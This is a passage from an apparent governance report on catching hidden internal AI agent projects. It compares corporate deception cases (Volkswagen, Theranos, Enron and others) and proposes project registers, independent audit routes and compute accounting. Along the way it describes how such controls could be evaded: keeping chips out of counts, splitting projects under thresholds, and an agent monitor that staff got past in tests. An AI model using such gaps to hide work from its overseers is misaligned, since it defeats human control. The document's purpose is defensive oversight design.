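Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.51 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud, so it did not find Boeing's account of his guilt proved beyond reasonable doubt. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to put an adequate compliance programme in place (*United States v. Boeing Company*). The department nevertheless agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, in a deal worth $1.1 billion (FLYING, *Justice Department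 Reaches Non-Prosecution Deal with Boeing Over 737 Max Crashes*). Two senators had warned that letting the company and its executives avoid accountability would be a "serious mistake" (OPB, 2025).

### Theranos's laboratory

Theranos claimed that its own small analyser could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to the US securities regulator's complaint against the company (SEC, 2018), the analyser could run only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on offer. Theranos ran another 50 or 60 on other manufacturers' machines that it had modified, and did the rest on standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive and chairman, and Ramesh Balwani, the president, concealed this from investors and from Walgreens, the pharmacy chain whose shops offered the tests.

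Theranos hid the limits of its devices largely by staging demonstrations. According to the SEC, in the summer of 2013 Holmes had Theranos devices placed in a room where staff took blood from Walgreens executives. Staff then ran some of the tests on modified machines elsewhere. She also had rows of a newer device, the miniLab, placed in the clinical laboratory and led the executives past them, although Theranos never used a miniLab on a patient's sample. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal court's opinion upholding the convictions, describes other demonstrations in which the device in front of the guests ran a "null protocol" while staff tested some of the blood on other companies' machines.

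The evidence that Theranos deceived its inspectors is more mixed. Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director, testified that on days when regulators visited, Balwani let nobody in or out of "Normandy", the laboratory that held the company's own machines. The Mountain View Voice reported that Holmes had emailed staff in December 2013 about the route inspectors would take and how to avoid certain areas. An employee replied that paper would cover the bulletin boards. Holmes's lawyer argued that this was to protect trade secrets. Rosendorff answered, "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?" But he also agreed that he had not hidden Normandy and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked. They found only minor deficiencies. Whatever the motive, inspectors who followed the company's route would have missed Normandy unless they asked to see every room where Theranos tested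 patients' blood.

Two drug companies already had doubts about Theranos. Celgene found that Theranos's results did not match those from its usual laboratory, and told Theranos in April 2012 that it would stay with standard methods. A Pfizer representative found Theranos's answers to technical questions evasive, and Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. Their doubts did not stop Walgreens or later investors. Holmes put Pfizer's logo on a favourable report and described it to Walgreens as independent validation. A call to Pfizer would have disproved this, much as Murati checked what Altman had told her by messaging Jason Kwon.

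Employees told Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed their concerns or shifted the blame, that the machines were unreliable. Erika Cheung, a laboratory worker, went to the authorities. She testified that Theranos had gone to "extreme lengths" to conceal what was happening there, according to Dark Daily. In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal revealed that Theranos was using competitors' machines, according to Fortune (2018). Late that year federal inspectors arrived unannounced and found failures that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Surprise may explain the contrast with the earlier visit, but the inspections were two years apart and the later inspectors had more reason to be suspicious.

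Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018 without admitting or denying its allegations. Juries then convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud. Holmes was serving 135 months in prison and Balwani 155 when an appeals court upheld their convictions in February 2025, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. The court also upheld an order to repay investors $452 million. Holmes's jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, and neither trial was about deceiving inspectors, so her convictions establish only that she defrauded investors.

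### Enron's partnerships

Enron's directors knew about the partnerships that helped to ruin the energy company, and had approved the most important ones. In 1999 they allowed Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, to run and invest in two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. They discussed the conflict of interest openly and set up controls to contain it. The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were required to approve every transaction, and later so was the president, Jeffrey Skilling. One board committee was to review the transactions annually, and another was to check what Fastow earned from them.

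*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), prepared for Enron's board, found that the controls existed mainly on paper. The accounting and risk officers took a narrow view of their roles, and neither set up a procedure for identifying all the LJM transactions. Skilling was barely involved, although management had told directors otherwise. The annual reviews were brief presentations. Fastow made more than $30 million from LJM, but nobody asked him how much he was making until October 2001, after journalists had taken an interest.

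Directors were also misled about what some transactions did. In a genuine hedge, an outside party takes on the risk of an investment losing value. Enron's hedges were with entities funded mainly by Enron's own shares, so if the shares and the investments fell together, the entities could not pay. The arrangement offset Enron's losses on paper, and Powers and colleagues concluded that it had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little over a year. In the second half of 2000, these entities supplied $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. When two of them ran short in March 2001, Enron moved more than $800 million in contracts for its own shares into them, apparently without telling the board.

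Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, managed an earlier partnership, Chewco, from 1997. The investigators saw no evidence that anyone told the chairman or the board about his role. Enron could keep a related venture's debts off its balance sheet only if an independent investor put up at least 3% of Chewco's capital. Enron could not find one, borrowed nearly all the money, and left the debts off anyway. Kopper and a friend received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000.

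The company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the directors false reassurance. It charged $5.7 million for advice on these transactions and approved the accounting. In February 2001 it told the audit committee that it had reviewed the disclosures for adequacy, though its partners had discussed their concerns by email a week earlier.

The hedges failed when share prices fell. Enron announced a $544 million charge on 16 October 2001, and the following month it corrected its accounts back to 1997. Its bankruptcy filing on 2 December was the largest in American history at the time, according to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). Fastow later received a six-year prison sentence.

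Powers and colleagues did not blame the directors for lacking information that others had withheld, but did blame them for failing to demand more. One of the three investigators had been an Enron director and took no part in that judgment. Fastow and Kopper largely refused to be interviewed, so the report is stronger on what the board failed to do than on what the two men intended. Enron is probably the most useful of the six cases for a director of an AI company, because its directors had identified the risk, assigned people to manage it and heard regularly that all was well.

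### Cruise and Dragonfly

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show the regulators video of the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings.

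The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive them. That may be too generous, since Cruise had also sent the federal road-safety regulator a written report that left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it heard about the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024. That November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

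Google's Dragonfly is closer to a hidden agent project than the other cases are, because it was internal software that never reached the public. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google had been developing a censored search engine for China since the spring of 2017, and that only a few hundred of its roughly 88,000 employees knew about it. In November The Intercept reported that the project's leaders had shut members of the privacy and security teams out of important meetings and had tried to limit their review. One source, former Google privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger, spoke on the record.

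Google described Dragonfly as exploratory and told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project. No court or official investigator has tested The Intercept's account, and Google paid no penalty. If the account is right, senior managers authorised the project while the staff who were supposed to assess its risks had only partial access to it, so their review could not expose the rest. The project came to light because employees talked to a journalist.

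### The cases compared

| Case | What was hidden, and from whom | Description given | Who knew | Control that failed, and why | How long | What exposed it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Test-cheating software, from US regulators and customers | "Acoustic function" internally; "clean diesel" in public | At least six supervisors, and engineers under them | Certification: relied on the carmaker's list and a predictable test | 2006 to 2015 | University road tests, then an employee | $4.3 billion, plus about $11 billion in compensation and clean-up |
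| Boeing | Wider use of MCAS, from the FAA's training group | Software for one extreme turn | Many knew of the change; two pilots allegedly knew the group had not heard | Training review: relied on those pilots | November 2016 to October 2018 | A fatal crash | $2.51 billion in 2021; $1.1 billion deal in 2025 |
| Theranos | Use of other makers' machines, from investors and Walgreens | Tests on the company's own analyser | Two top executives and laboratory staff | Customers' and investors' checks: relied on staged demonstrations | 2013 to 2015 | An insider, a newspaper and a surprise inspection | Prison terms of 135 and 155 months; $452 million restitution |
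| Enron | Fastow's profits, Kopper's role and the emptiness of the hedges, from the board and investors | Hedges and asset sales | Unclear; at least six employees profited | Reviews by officers and committees: barely carried out | 1997 to 2001 | Falling share prices, then press reports | Bankruptcy; six years in prison for Fastow |
| Cruise | The dragging of a pedestrian, from regulators | A collision after another driver's crash | More than 100 employees | Crash reporting: relied on the company's account | Days to weeks, depending on the agency | Another government agency | $2 million in federal penalties; permits suspended |
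| Dragonfly | A censored search engine, from most staff and in part from privacy and security reviewers | Exploratory work | A few hundred employees | Privacy and security review: project leaders reportedly restricted it | Spring 2017 to August 2018 | Employees and a journalist | None |

In five of the six cases, the overseers knew that the car, aircraft, laboratory, partnership or crash existed but had a wrong or incomplete description of it. A director who checked only that every project was on a list would have missed what was hidden in all five.

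Several hidden projects had harmless-sounding names, such as "acoustic function" and "hedge", but such names are a poor clue because nearly everything called by them is what it sounds like. Overseers can learn more by asking for a demonstration under conditions they choose. Theranos did give Walgreens executives demonstrations, but Theranos controlled the conditions.

At the start, these companies told selective truths more often than outright lies. Boeing told one FAA office about MCAS. Volkswagen briefed regulators thoroughly on everything except the function that mattered, and Cruise had a video it could point to. People who have received a lot of accurate information tend to feel well informed, which makes it harder for them to notice what is missing. The lies usually came later, when somebody asked a direct question. Direct questions are worth asking even of people who may lie, because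 a false answer is easier to disprove than an omission and leaves the person who gave it exposed.

Several reviewers gave approval because the required procedure had been followed, without examining the substance. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test, and Enron's audit committee held annual reviews of the LJM transactions without examining their terms. An AI company's safety committee could likewise approve a project because its form was complete, even though no member had looked at what the agent was doing.

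Discovery also took longer than it needed to. Celgene had unfavourable test results three years before the press exposed Theranos, and Volkswagen resisted for well over a year after the road tests. It told CARB the truth only once CARB could credibly refuse to certify the next year's cars. An overseer who has a suspicious measurement but no power to stop anything may receive only a series of plausible explanations, as OpenAI's directors did.

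### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between these cases and a hidden agent project is that outsiders could get hold of most of these companies' products. University researchers could test a Volkswagen without asking Volkswagen, and a patient who doubted a Theranos result could pay another laboratory to repeat the test. Aircraft crashes are public events. Outsiders can't test an agent that works only inside its developer, and any harm it does may look like an ordinary software fault. These cases came out through a measurement, an accident, a journalist or an insider. For a hidden agent project, only the insider is clearly still available, since a journalist would usually need one, as with Dragonfly.

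A hidden AI project may also have fewer insiders who could expose it. Volkswagen needed engineers to write, repair and refine the software that cheated emissions tests, and some of them objected at each stage. A smaller team using capable agents could do comparable work. Its members may also see less reason to object. Volkswagen's engineers knew that cheating the tests was wrong, but a researcher on an undeclared AI project might reasonably take the secrecy for ordinary commercial caution.

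Overseers inside an AI company have access that the West Virginia researchers lacked. They can demand records, question staff and run the agent themselves. An agent also uses chips that the company has to pay for and allocate, so hiding a large project means falsifying or mislabelling records kept by people outside the team. Volkswagen's engineers never had to explain a comparable expense. The comparison suggests that people inside the company, but outside the project's team, have to do the kind of measurement that outsiders did to catch Volkswagen.

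Exposed cases are also a biased sample of hidden projects. Suppose companies hid 100 projects, 20 in products and 80 purely in-house, and that half of the product projects eventually came to light but only one in 20 of the in-house projects did. The public would learn of 10 product projects and 4 in-house ones, so most known cases would involve a product even though four-fifths of the hidden projects did not. If products are easier to catch, any collection of scandals will be skewed in this way, and so will statistics on how frauds are detected. The known durations are biased too, because projects that were never exposed may have stayed hidden for longer than Volkswagen's nine years.

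The sample also leaves out schemes that ended early. If a supervisor at another carmaker listened to the engineers in 2006 and cancelled the software, there was no prosecution and no statement of facts. The six cases are well known because controls failed, so they are poor evidence that internal objections and board reviews seldom work.

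## Deciding what must be reported, and to whom

An overseer can call a project hidden only if somebody had a duty to report it. Without a clear rule, an executive who kept an agent from the board can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody asked to be told. Company law gives directors a general duty to stay informed, but each company must work out which AI projects that covers.

### The directors' duty to stay informed

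OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company and its shareholders. Their duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information.

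Shareholders can bring a Caremark claim by arguing either that directors never set up a reporting system, or that the system produced warnings ("red flags") that directors consciously ignored. The first argument is more relevant to hidden projects, because directors can't ignore warnings they never received.

For years that argument looked almost unusable, because nearly every company has some compliance department. *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) made it more practical. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers received warnings about food safety during a crucial period, but the directors heard nothing. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no procedure for passing reports up to it. A lower court dismissed the claim because Blue Bell did have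 controls, even if they worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and the complaint supported an inference that the board itself had no way of monitoring it.

In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors relied on whatever management chose to tell them. Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed, and they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

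Officers have had the same duty since January 2023, when Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that the company's former head of human resources had to watch for red flags in his own area and either deal with them or report them upward. Officers are generally responsible only for their own areas, but one who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it because it concerns another area. At an AI developer, this could apply to a head of research who knows that a team is running an agent illegally, even if the team reports to another executive.

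These claims are very hard to win. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors or officers knew they were failing in their duty, and carelessness is not enough. Shiman's *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) examined every Delaware Caremark case since the doctrine began and concluded that courts rarely impose liability, although fear of it has changed how boards behave. The Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's rulings were all preliminary, so the judges assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. The McDonald's suit failed within weeks, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The first Caremark claim to reach a full trial, again over Blue Bell, was not heard until March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) considered the directors very likely to win, even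 though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

Some Caremark claims survive a motion to dismiss. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes a September 2025 ruling that allowed claims to proceed against former directors and officers of a drug company who had allegedly failed to set up systems for overseeing compliance with drug regulations. A court might well consider the safety of AI models as central to an AI developer as drug compliance is to a drug company. But *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by May 2026.

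The law is weakest against outright deception. Under the McDonald's ruling, directors and senior officers may assume that employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect otherwise, so a board that an executive has skilfully deceived will usually not have breached its legal duties. Directors who want to catch deception have to ask for more than the courts require.

Asking for more reports can create evidence for a later lawsuit, but a second Boeing case suggests that lawyers sometimes exaggerate this risk. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued, and filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that the board had received over three years. Zurn, the same judge as in 2021, dismissed the case in August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery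 Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, explain that she treated the reports as proof that directors were doing their job.

The board received a great deal of information and had even agreed to slow production for the sake of quality, but the workers had made no record of removing the bolts. More reporting to the board would not have helped unless someone had recorded the removal.

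### What should trigger an entry

A project register is a single list, open to overseers, of all AI development projects and internal deployments above a set threshold. Each entry should describe a project rather than a single agent, because a large developer runs so many agents at once that a list of them would quickly go out of date. A project can be defined as work with one purpose, one responsible person and one set of permissions, however many copies of the agent are running.

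The company then has to decide which projects need an entry. Computing use is the easiest trigger to measure, but the usual measure, the computation used to train a model, would miss most agents. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Suppose a team runs an existing model as an agent for 30 days on 800 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Running the model doesn't count as training, and even if it did, the total would be roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of California's threshold.

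A threshold in chip-hours that covered any use of the chips would catch this project, which uses 576,000 chip-hours (800 chips × 720 hours). It would still miss a researcher who retrains a small private variant of a model over a weekend. A team could also split its work into several projects that each stay under the limit. Adding up all the chip-hours that one person or team uses in a quarter makes splitting harder, though not impossible.

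Autonomy is harder to measure. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking whether people leave a model to work without direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A company could require an entry for any agent that works this way for more than an hour. But an agent that stops every ten minutes for approval would not need an entry, even if the person approving never reads what it has done.

Access to company systems is probably the most useful trigger. An agent that can alter training code, read model weights, start a training run or change the software that monitors other agents can do serious damage with very little computing. Somebody outside the team usually has to grant these permissions, so a second person knows about the project. This trigger fails if the agent works through an employee's login, because the records then show only the employee. It also misses agents that need no special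 access. An executive could use an agent with only a web browser and a few documents to plan a lobbying campaign or profile the company's directors.

If using agents for AI research triggers reporting, nearly every team at an AI developer will meet that condition, because engineers use coding agents all day. One entry could cover a standard tool that thousands of people use in the standard way. A team would need its own entry once it retrained the model, gave it extra permissions or wrote its own standing instructions for it. The research trigger is still useful, because the scenarios that worry Stix and colleagues most begin with agents that improve other AI systems. But a team could fall outside it by describing the same work as maintenance.

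A change of purpose should also require an entry, since a harmless project can become risky without using more chips or gaining new permissions. But the team may be the only people who know that the purpose has changed. If the original description was as vague as "improving engineering productivity", they may never have to report a change.

These triggers work best if any one of them is enough to require an entry. A project should also go on the register, whatever its size, if somebody asks colleagues to keep it from people who would normally review it. This rule would have covered Google's Dragonfly project, if its leaders restricted the privacy and security reviews as reported. It would not catch people who keep a project quiet without asking anyone else to.

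### Who signs, and what forces an update

The person who runs a project knows most about it and should write the entry. An executive should also sign it and be answerable for the stated purpose. Someone outside the project's chain of command, such as the manager who grants access to training systems, should sign to confirm the permissions and computing budget. This third signature matters most if the other two people are lying. It would also have helped at Boeing, where the two technical pilots did not know at first that MCAS had changed.

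Requiring a named person to sign a project's description turns an omission into a false statement by that person. This can help shareholders in a Delaware court, where they have to prove what an officer knew. A signature won't stop a determined liar, but honest staff may hesitate to sign a description they know is incomplete.

The rule should apply to projects run by the chief executive. Another officer would need to countersign the entries for these projects, and the entries should go straight to a board committee, because a subordinate is in a poor position to challenge them.

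Charnock and colleagues propose that developers file a new report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They admit that "significant change" still needs a definition. They discuss requiring an update when a change invalidates the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. They would still want companies to report new uses in sensitive work such as AI research, even when the existing safety case covers them.

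Any test of significance is imperfect because the project team applies it. It can also miss gradual change, as with Kwon and Casper's hypothetical system, which is retrained daily but never changes much from one day to the next. A company can address this by comparing the system with the version described in its last signed entry rather than yesterday's. It can also list changes that the team must always treat as significant: a new base model, a new permission, a longer period of unsupervised work, a new purpose or a new limit on who may know. The team should update the entry before making any of these changes. If nothing has changed after 90 days, the signatories confirm that in writing. The register keeps every earlier version of the entry.

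Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent updates could lead companies to rush their reports or fill them in badly. The workload seems manageable, though. If a company has 1,000 projects and each needs an hour every quarter, the total is 4,000 hours a year, or the work of about two full-time employees.

### An entry for a coding agent

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They designed these for reports to regulators and the public, but the categories also suit an internal register, which mainly needs the addition of a complete count of projects. They considered asking developers for the total number of internal deployments but gave it lower priority than what the models do and how people supervise them. That may be right for judging risk, but an overseer looking for hidden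 projects needs the count first, because they can't tell whether a list is complete without knowing how many projects it should contain.

The entry below is invented. It describes an agent that repairs software inside an AI company.

| Part of the entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fixes failing tests and proposes repairs to the code that trains the company's models. Started on 12 January. |
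| Capabilities | An unreleased model, retrained from a public one on the company's own code. Scores 8 points above the public model on an internal coding test. Accounts for 3% of the computing spent on running models in-house. |
| Usage | Works for up to six hours without direction. An engineer reviews every change to training code before it takes effect. |
| Safety mitigations | An automated monitor reads every session. In a two-week test, staff got harmful changes past the monitor in 4 of 200 attempts. |
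| Governance | The agent may not start training runs, change model weights or edit the monitor. 140 engineers can use it. Any safety lead can stop it. |
| Signatures | Project lead, vice-president for infrastructure, and head of access control. Next confirmation due by 12 April. |

Nearly every line of the entry can be checked. For example, if the logs show the agent working for 20 hours without direction, the entry is false. A team that wanted to reveal less would write that the agent "assists engineers under appropriate human oversight", which nobody could disprove from the logs. Whoever keeps the register should send back an entry that vague.

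Suppose that in February the team decides to let the agent start small training runs so that it can test its own repairs. This is sensible, but it breaks a limit listed under governance, so the team has to update the entry first. In March the team asks the agent to look for changes that would make training cheaper. The agent needs no new permissions and its computing use barely changes, but it is now doing AI research, so the purpose stated in the entry is wrong.

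An overseer who compared the January and March entries would see within minutes that a repair tool had become a research agent. If the team had updated only the permissions, the register would still list the agent as a repair tool but would also show that it could start training runs. That mismatch would give the overseer good reason to ask the team what the agent is for.

### Routes that avoid the chief executive

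A register is of little use to directors if the chief executive decides which entries they see. They would then depend on that person as heavily as OpenAI's former directors depended on Altman.

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes that AI developers divide responsibility for risk as banks and many other companies do. The researchers and engineers who build and run a system manage its risks day to day. Separate risk and compliance staff advise them and check their work. Internal auditors examine how well this arrangement works, and report to the board.

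For a register, this means that project teams write the entries, safety staff read and question them, and auditors test whether the register is complete and accurate. Safety staff usually answer to the same executives as the project teams, so they can't easily audit the register themselves. Nor can auditors take over the safety staff's job, because they would end up auditing their own decisions.

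Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) makes the case for the auditors in more detail. They would look for risk controls that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and be a point of contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audit slows work down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can spot a bad practice.

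Capture is the most serious of these problems for anyone looking for a hidden project. A chief executive who sets the chief auditor's pay can influence what the auditor investigates. The board's committee should therefore appoint the chief auditor, set the budget and pay, approve any dismissal, and meet the auditor regularly without executives present. A lack of technical skill is also a problem, because an accountant may not realise what it means for a coding agent to be able to start training runs. An AI company's audit team needs at least a few people who could have built the agent themselves.

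Stix and colleagues suggest two other bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, to supervise decisions about internal systems through technical monitoring and human review. Either could run a register well. But if both answered to the chief executive, directors would still have no independent source of information.

A board committee with its own staff could review the company's register of AI agent projects. Directors are part-time, and few have the hours or the expertise to read several hundred technical entries. Two or three employees who worked only for the committee could read them and prepare a short list for each meeting: new projects, changed purposes, overdue confirmations and every project with restricted access. These employees would need direct access to the register, because management's summary could leave out the project they were looking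 for.

OpenAI has a committee that could do this, the Safety and Security Committee. The company set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and he left it that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the company said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California kept the committee under the nonprofit. Kolter stayed off the for-profit company's board but gained the right to observe its meetings. This is a much stronger position than the old board had. But the power to stop a release does not help with an agent the company never intends to release, unless the committee also hears about internal projects.

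Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. Those directors don't owe their seats to investors, but this doesn't by itself bring them any information. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, reports of possible breaches went to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to pass serious ones on to the board. The company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who understood the technology well but was also responsible for research. A director would want a way to receive reports that didn't go through him, in case the hidden project was one of his own.

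### Whether registration would stifle exploration

Researchers may object that good ideas often start as unofficial side projects, which people would abandon if they had to declare them. Some evidence from other industries supports this. Scholars call such work "bootlegging", meaning research that employees do without formal approval but for the company's benefit, so it is not fraud.

In *Going Underground* (2014), Paola Criscuolo, Ammon Salter and Anne Ter Wal found that research staff at a large company who did more bootlegging tended to be more innovative. Their explanation is that secrecy lets people explore unfamiliar ground and delay judgement until an idea is strong enough to survive it. The association was stronger in units that were already innovative and where colleagues also bootlegged. But when the company made its research process more formal, people who increased their bootlegging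 became less likely to innovate.

Drawing on interviews at European companies, Peter Augsdorfer argued in *Bootlegging and Path Dependency* (2005) that employees who work on secret projects mostly stay close to what their employer already does, and that most of their results are modest improvements. If he is right, a company that discouraged some of this work would lose less than the famous success stories suggest.

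Neither study tested a register, and both measured benefits to the company, not risks to anyone else. The association Criscuolo and colleagues found may also partly reflect talented people being more confident about ignoring the rules, although the researchers tried to establish which way the effect ran. Still, their explanation deserves to be taken seriously. If early judgement kills new ideas, a register that made people apply for permission would do real harm.

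A researcher can tell an overseer about a project without asking permission or defending its merits. The entry need not go to the researcher's manager, who may be the most likely to cancel the project. Some experiments are also too small to trigger an entry. A researcher who tests an idea for a week on a few chips, with no access to training systems, would have nothing to declare.

Some researchers would still be discouraged, because people behave differently when they know they are being watched. That seems acceptable for agents that can alter training code or work for days unattended. Chemists who bootlegged research in the past used spare hours and leftover materials, whereas a researcher at an AI company can put hundreds of agents to work on a private idea, and a mistake could affect every model the company trains afterwards.

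### Secret teams with a named overseer

A skunkworks team can keep its work from colleagues and still report it. The name comes from the group that Kelly Johnson founded at Lockheed in 1943, which built some of the most secret aeroplanes of the Cold War. The military customer knew what the group was building even when most of Lockheed did not. Johnson's rules kept reports to a minimum but required thorough records of important work and a monthly review of costs.

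An AI company can do something similar by splitting a secret project's register entry in two. All safety staff can read the first part, which lists the project's code number, responsible executive, computing budget, permissions and next review date. The second part is sealed and contains the project's purpose, its results and a list of everyone who knows about it. Only named overseers can open the sealed part, and the register records each time they do.

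At least two people should have that access, for example the chief auditor and a director on the safety committee. A single overseer could be ill, too busy or too friendly with the team. Neither should owe their position to the executive in charge of the project, and at least one should be able to understand the technical work, with help from a cleared adviser if necessary.

The secrecy should also expire. After 90 days the team would have to explain to both overseers why colleagues still can't know, and the full committee would learn how many sealed projects existed and how old each one was. If the number rose from three to twelve in a year, directors could ask why without learning any trade secrets.

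The open half of the entry also lets the staff who manage the company's chips match the team's computing use to a code number without knowing what the project is for. When they find a large block of computing with no code number, they can report it without wondering whether it belongs to an authorised secret project.

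## Checking the list of projects against computing use

A register contains only the projects that people enter in it. To find any they left out, an overseer needs a second list that the project teams didn't write. An AI developer already has data it could use to build one, because it pays for every hour on its chips and its systems log which accounts used them.

Compute accounting means tracking what a company's AI chips did, to check the total against the declared projects. Many of the ideas behind it come from proposals for AI treaties that would require one country to show another that it had no secret training run. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, if inspectors know how many chips a developer has, and the developer claims to have kept nearly all of them busy, it can account for that much computing only by disclosing every job. A company's own auditors have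 an easier task, because they can ask for the job records. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls effective compute accounting technically challenging, and no AI developer appears to have published the result of such a check on itself.

### From the chip count to the unexplained share

Auditors start by counting every chip the company owns or rents. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so auditors have to count most of these companies' chips from contracts with cloud providers.

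The simplest way to defeat the method is to keep some chips out of the count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, warned that a developer could acquire chips without the inspectors' knowledge. Inside a company, a team might rent a few hundred chips from a small cloud provider and charge them to a departmental budget. An auditor should check payments to cloud providers and chip sellers as well as the infrastructure department's inventory. Short-term rentals are the easiest to miss, and they can be very large. Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term computing, according to the research firm Sacra.

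Next, the auditors collect the scheduler's log and the cloud providers' bills. The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips, and its log records which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. The bills list the chip-hours charged. If the company was billed for more chip-hours than the log accounts for, some chips either sat idle or did work that bypassed the scheduler.

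The auditors then assign each job to a registered project by its code number. This takes little effort if the scheduler rejects any job without a valid code. The remainder is the unexplained share:

unexplained share = (total chip-hours − assigned chip-hours) ÷ total chip-hours

The last step is to examine that remainder, starting with the largest blocks. Some of it will be recorded as idle time, which auditors have to verify like any other use, because anyone able to start a job outside the scheduler could otherwise hide it there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a processor to each chip that could confirm when the chip was idle or offline. Without such hardware, auditors can use the chips' own activity counters or the data centre's power meters, since a working chip draws far more electricity than an idle one.

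Chip-hours are a better unit for this check than FLOP, because converting chip time to FLOP requires an estimate of utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual conversion, which multiplies the chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, had to assume a utilisation of anything from 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Auditors who guessed the utilisation wrong could find a large discrepancy in an honest record. They need the conversion only to compare a block of computing with a legal threshold.

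### Keeping the records out of the project's hands

A project's managers should not be able to edit any record that auditors use to check the project. The infrastructure team can keep the scheduler logs and the finance department can keep the bills, with copies of both going automatically to internal audit. Scheduler administrators can usually delete the logs, so the audit copy has to be stored where they can't access it. Hourly copies would limit how much is lost in mass deletions like those at Volkswagen.

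This arrangement is weaker against a chief executive, who has authority over both infrastructure and finance. If a company rents its chips, its cloud provider holds a record that nobody at the company can alter, and the board's committee can ask the provider to send it the bills directly. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that belong to their parent companies, whose infrastructure departments could play a similar role. If a developer owns its data centres, its electricity supplier could provide an outside record of how much power they use.

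One provider's bill covers only that provider's chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need to share information with one another, because a customer could spread its work across several. A company's own auditors can work out its total use from its payments, unless a subsidiary or friendly investor is paying for chips on its behalf.

### What a 2% gap could contain

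A company with 100,000 chips would have 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month (100,000 × 720). If auditors couldn't explain 2% of that, 1.44 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for, equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month. That much computing would cost between $2.2 million and $4.3 million at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

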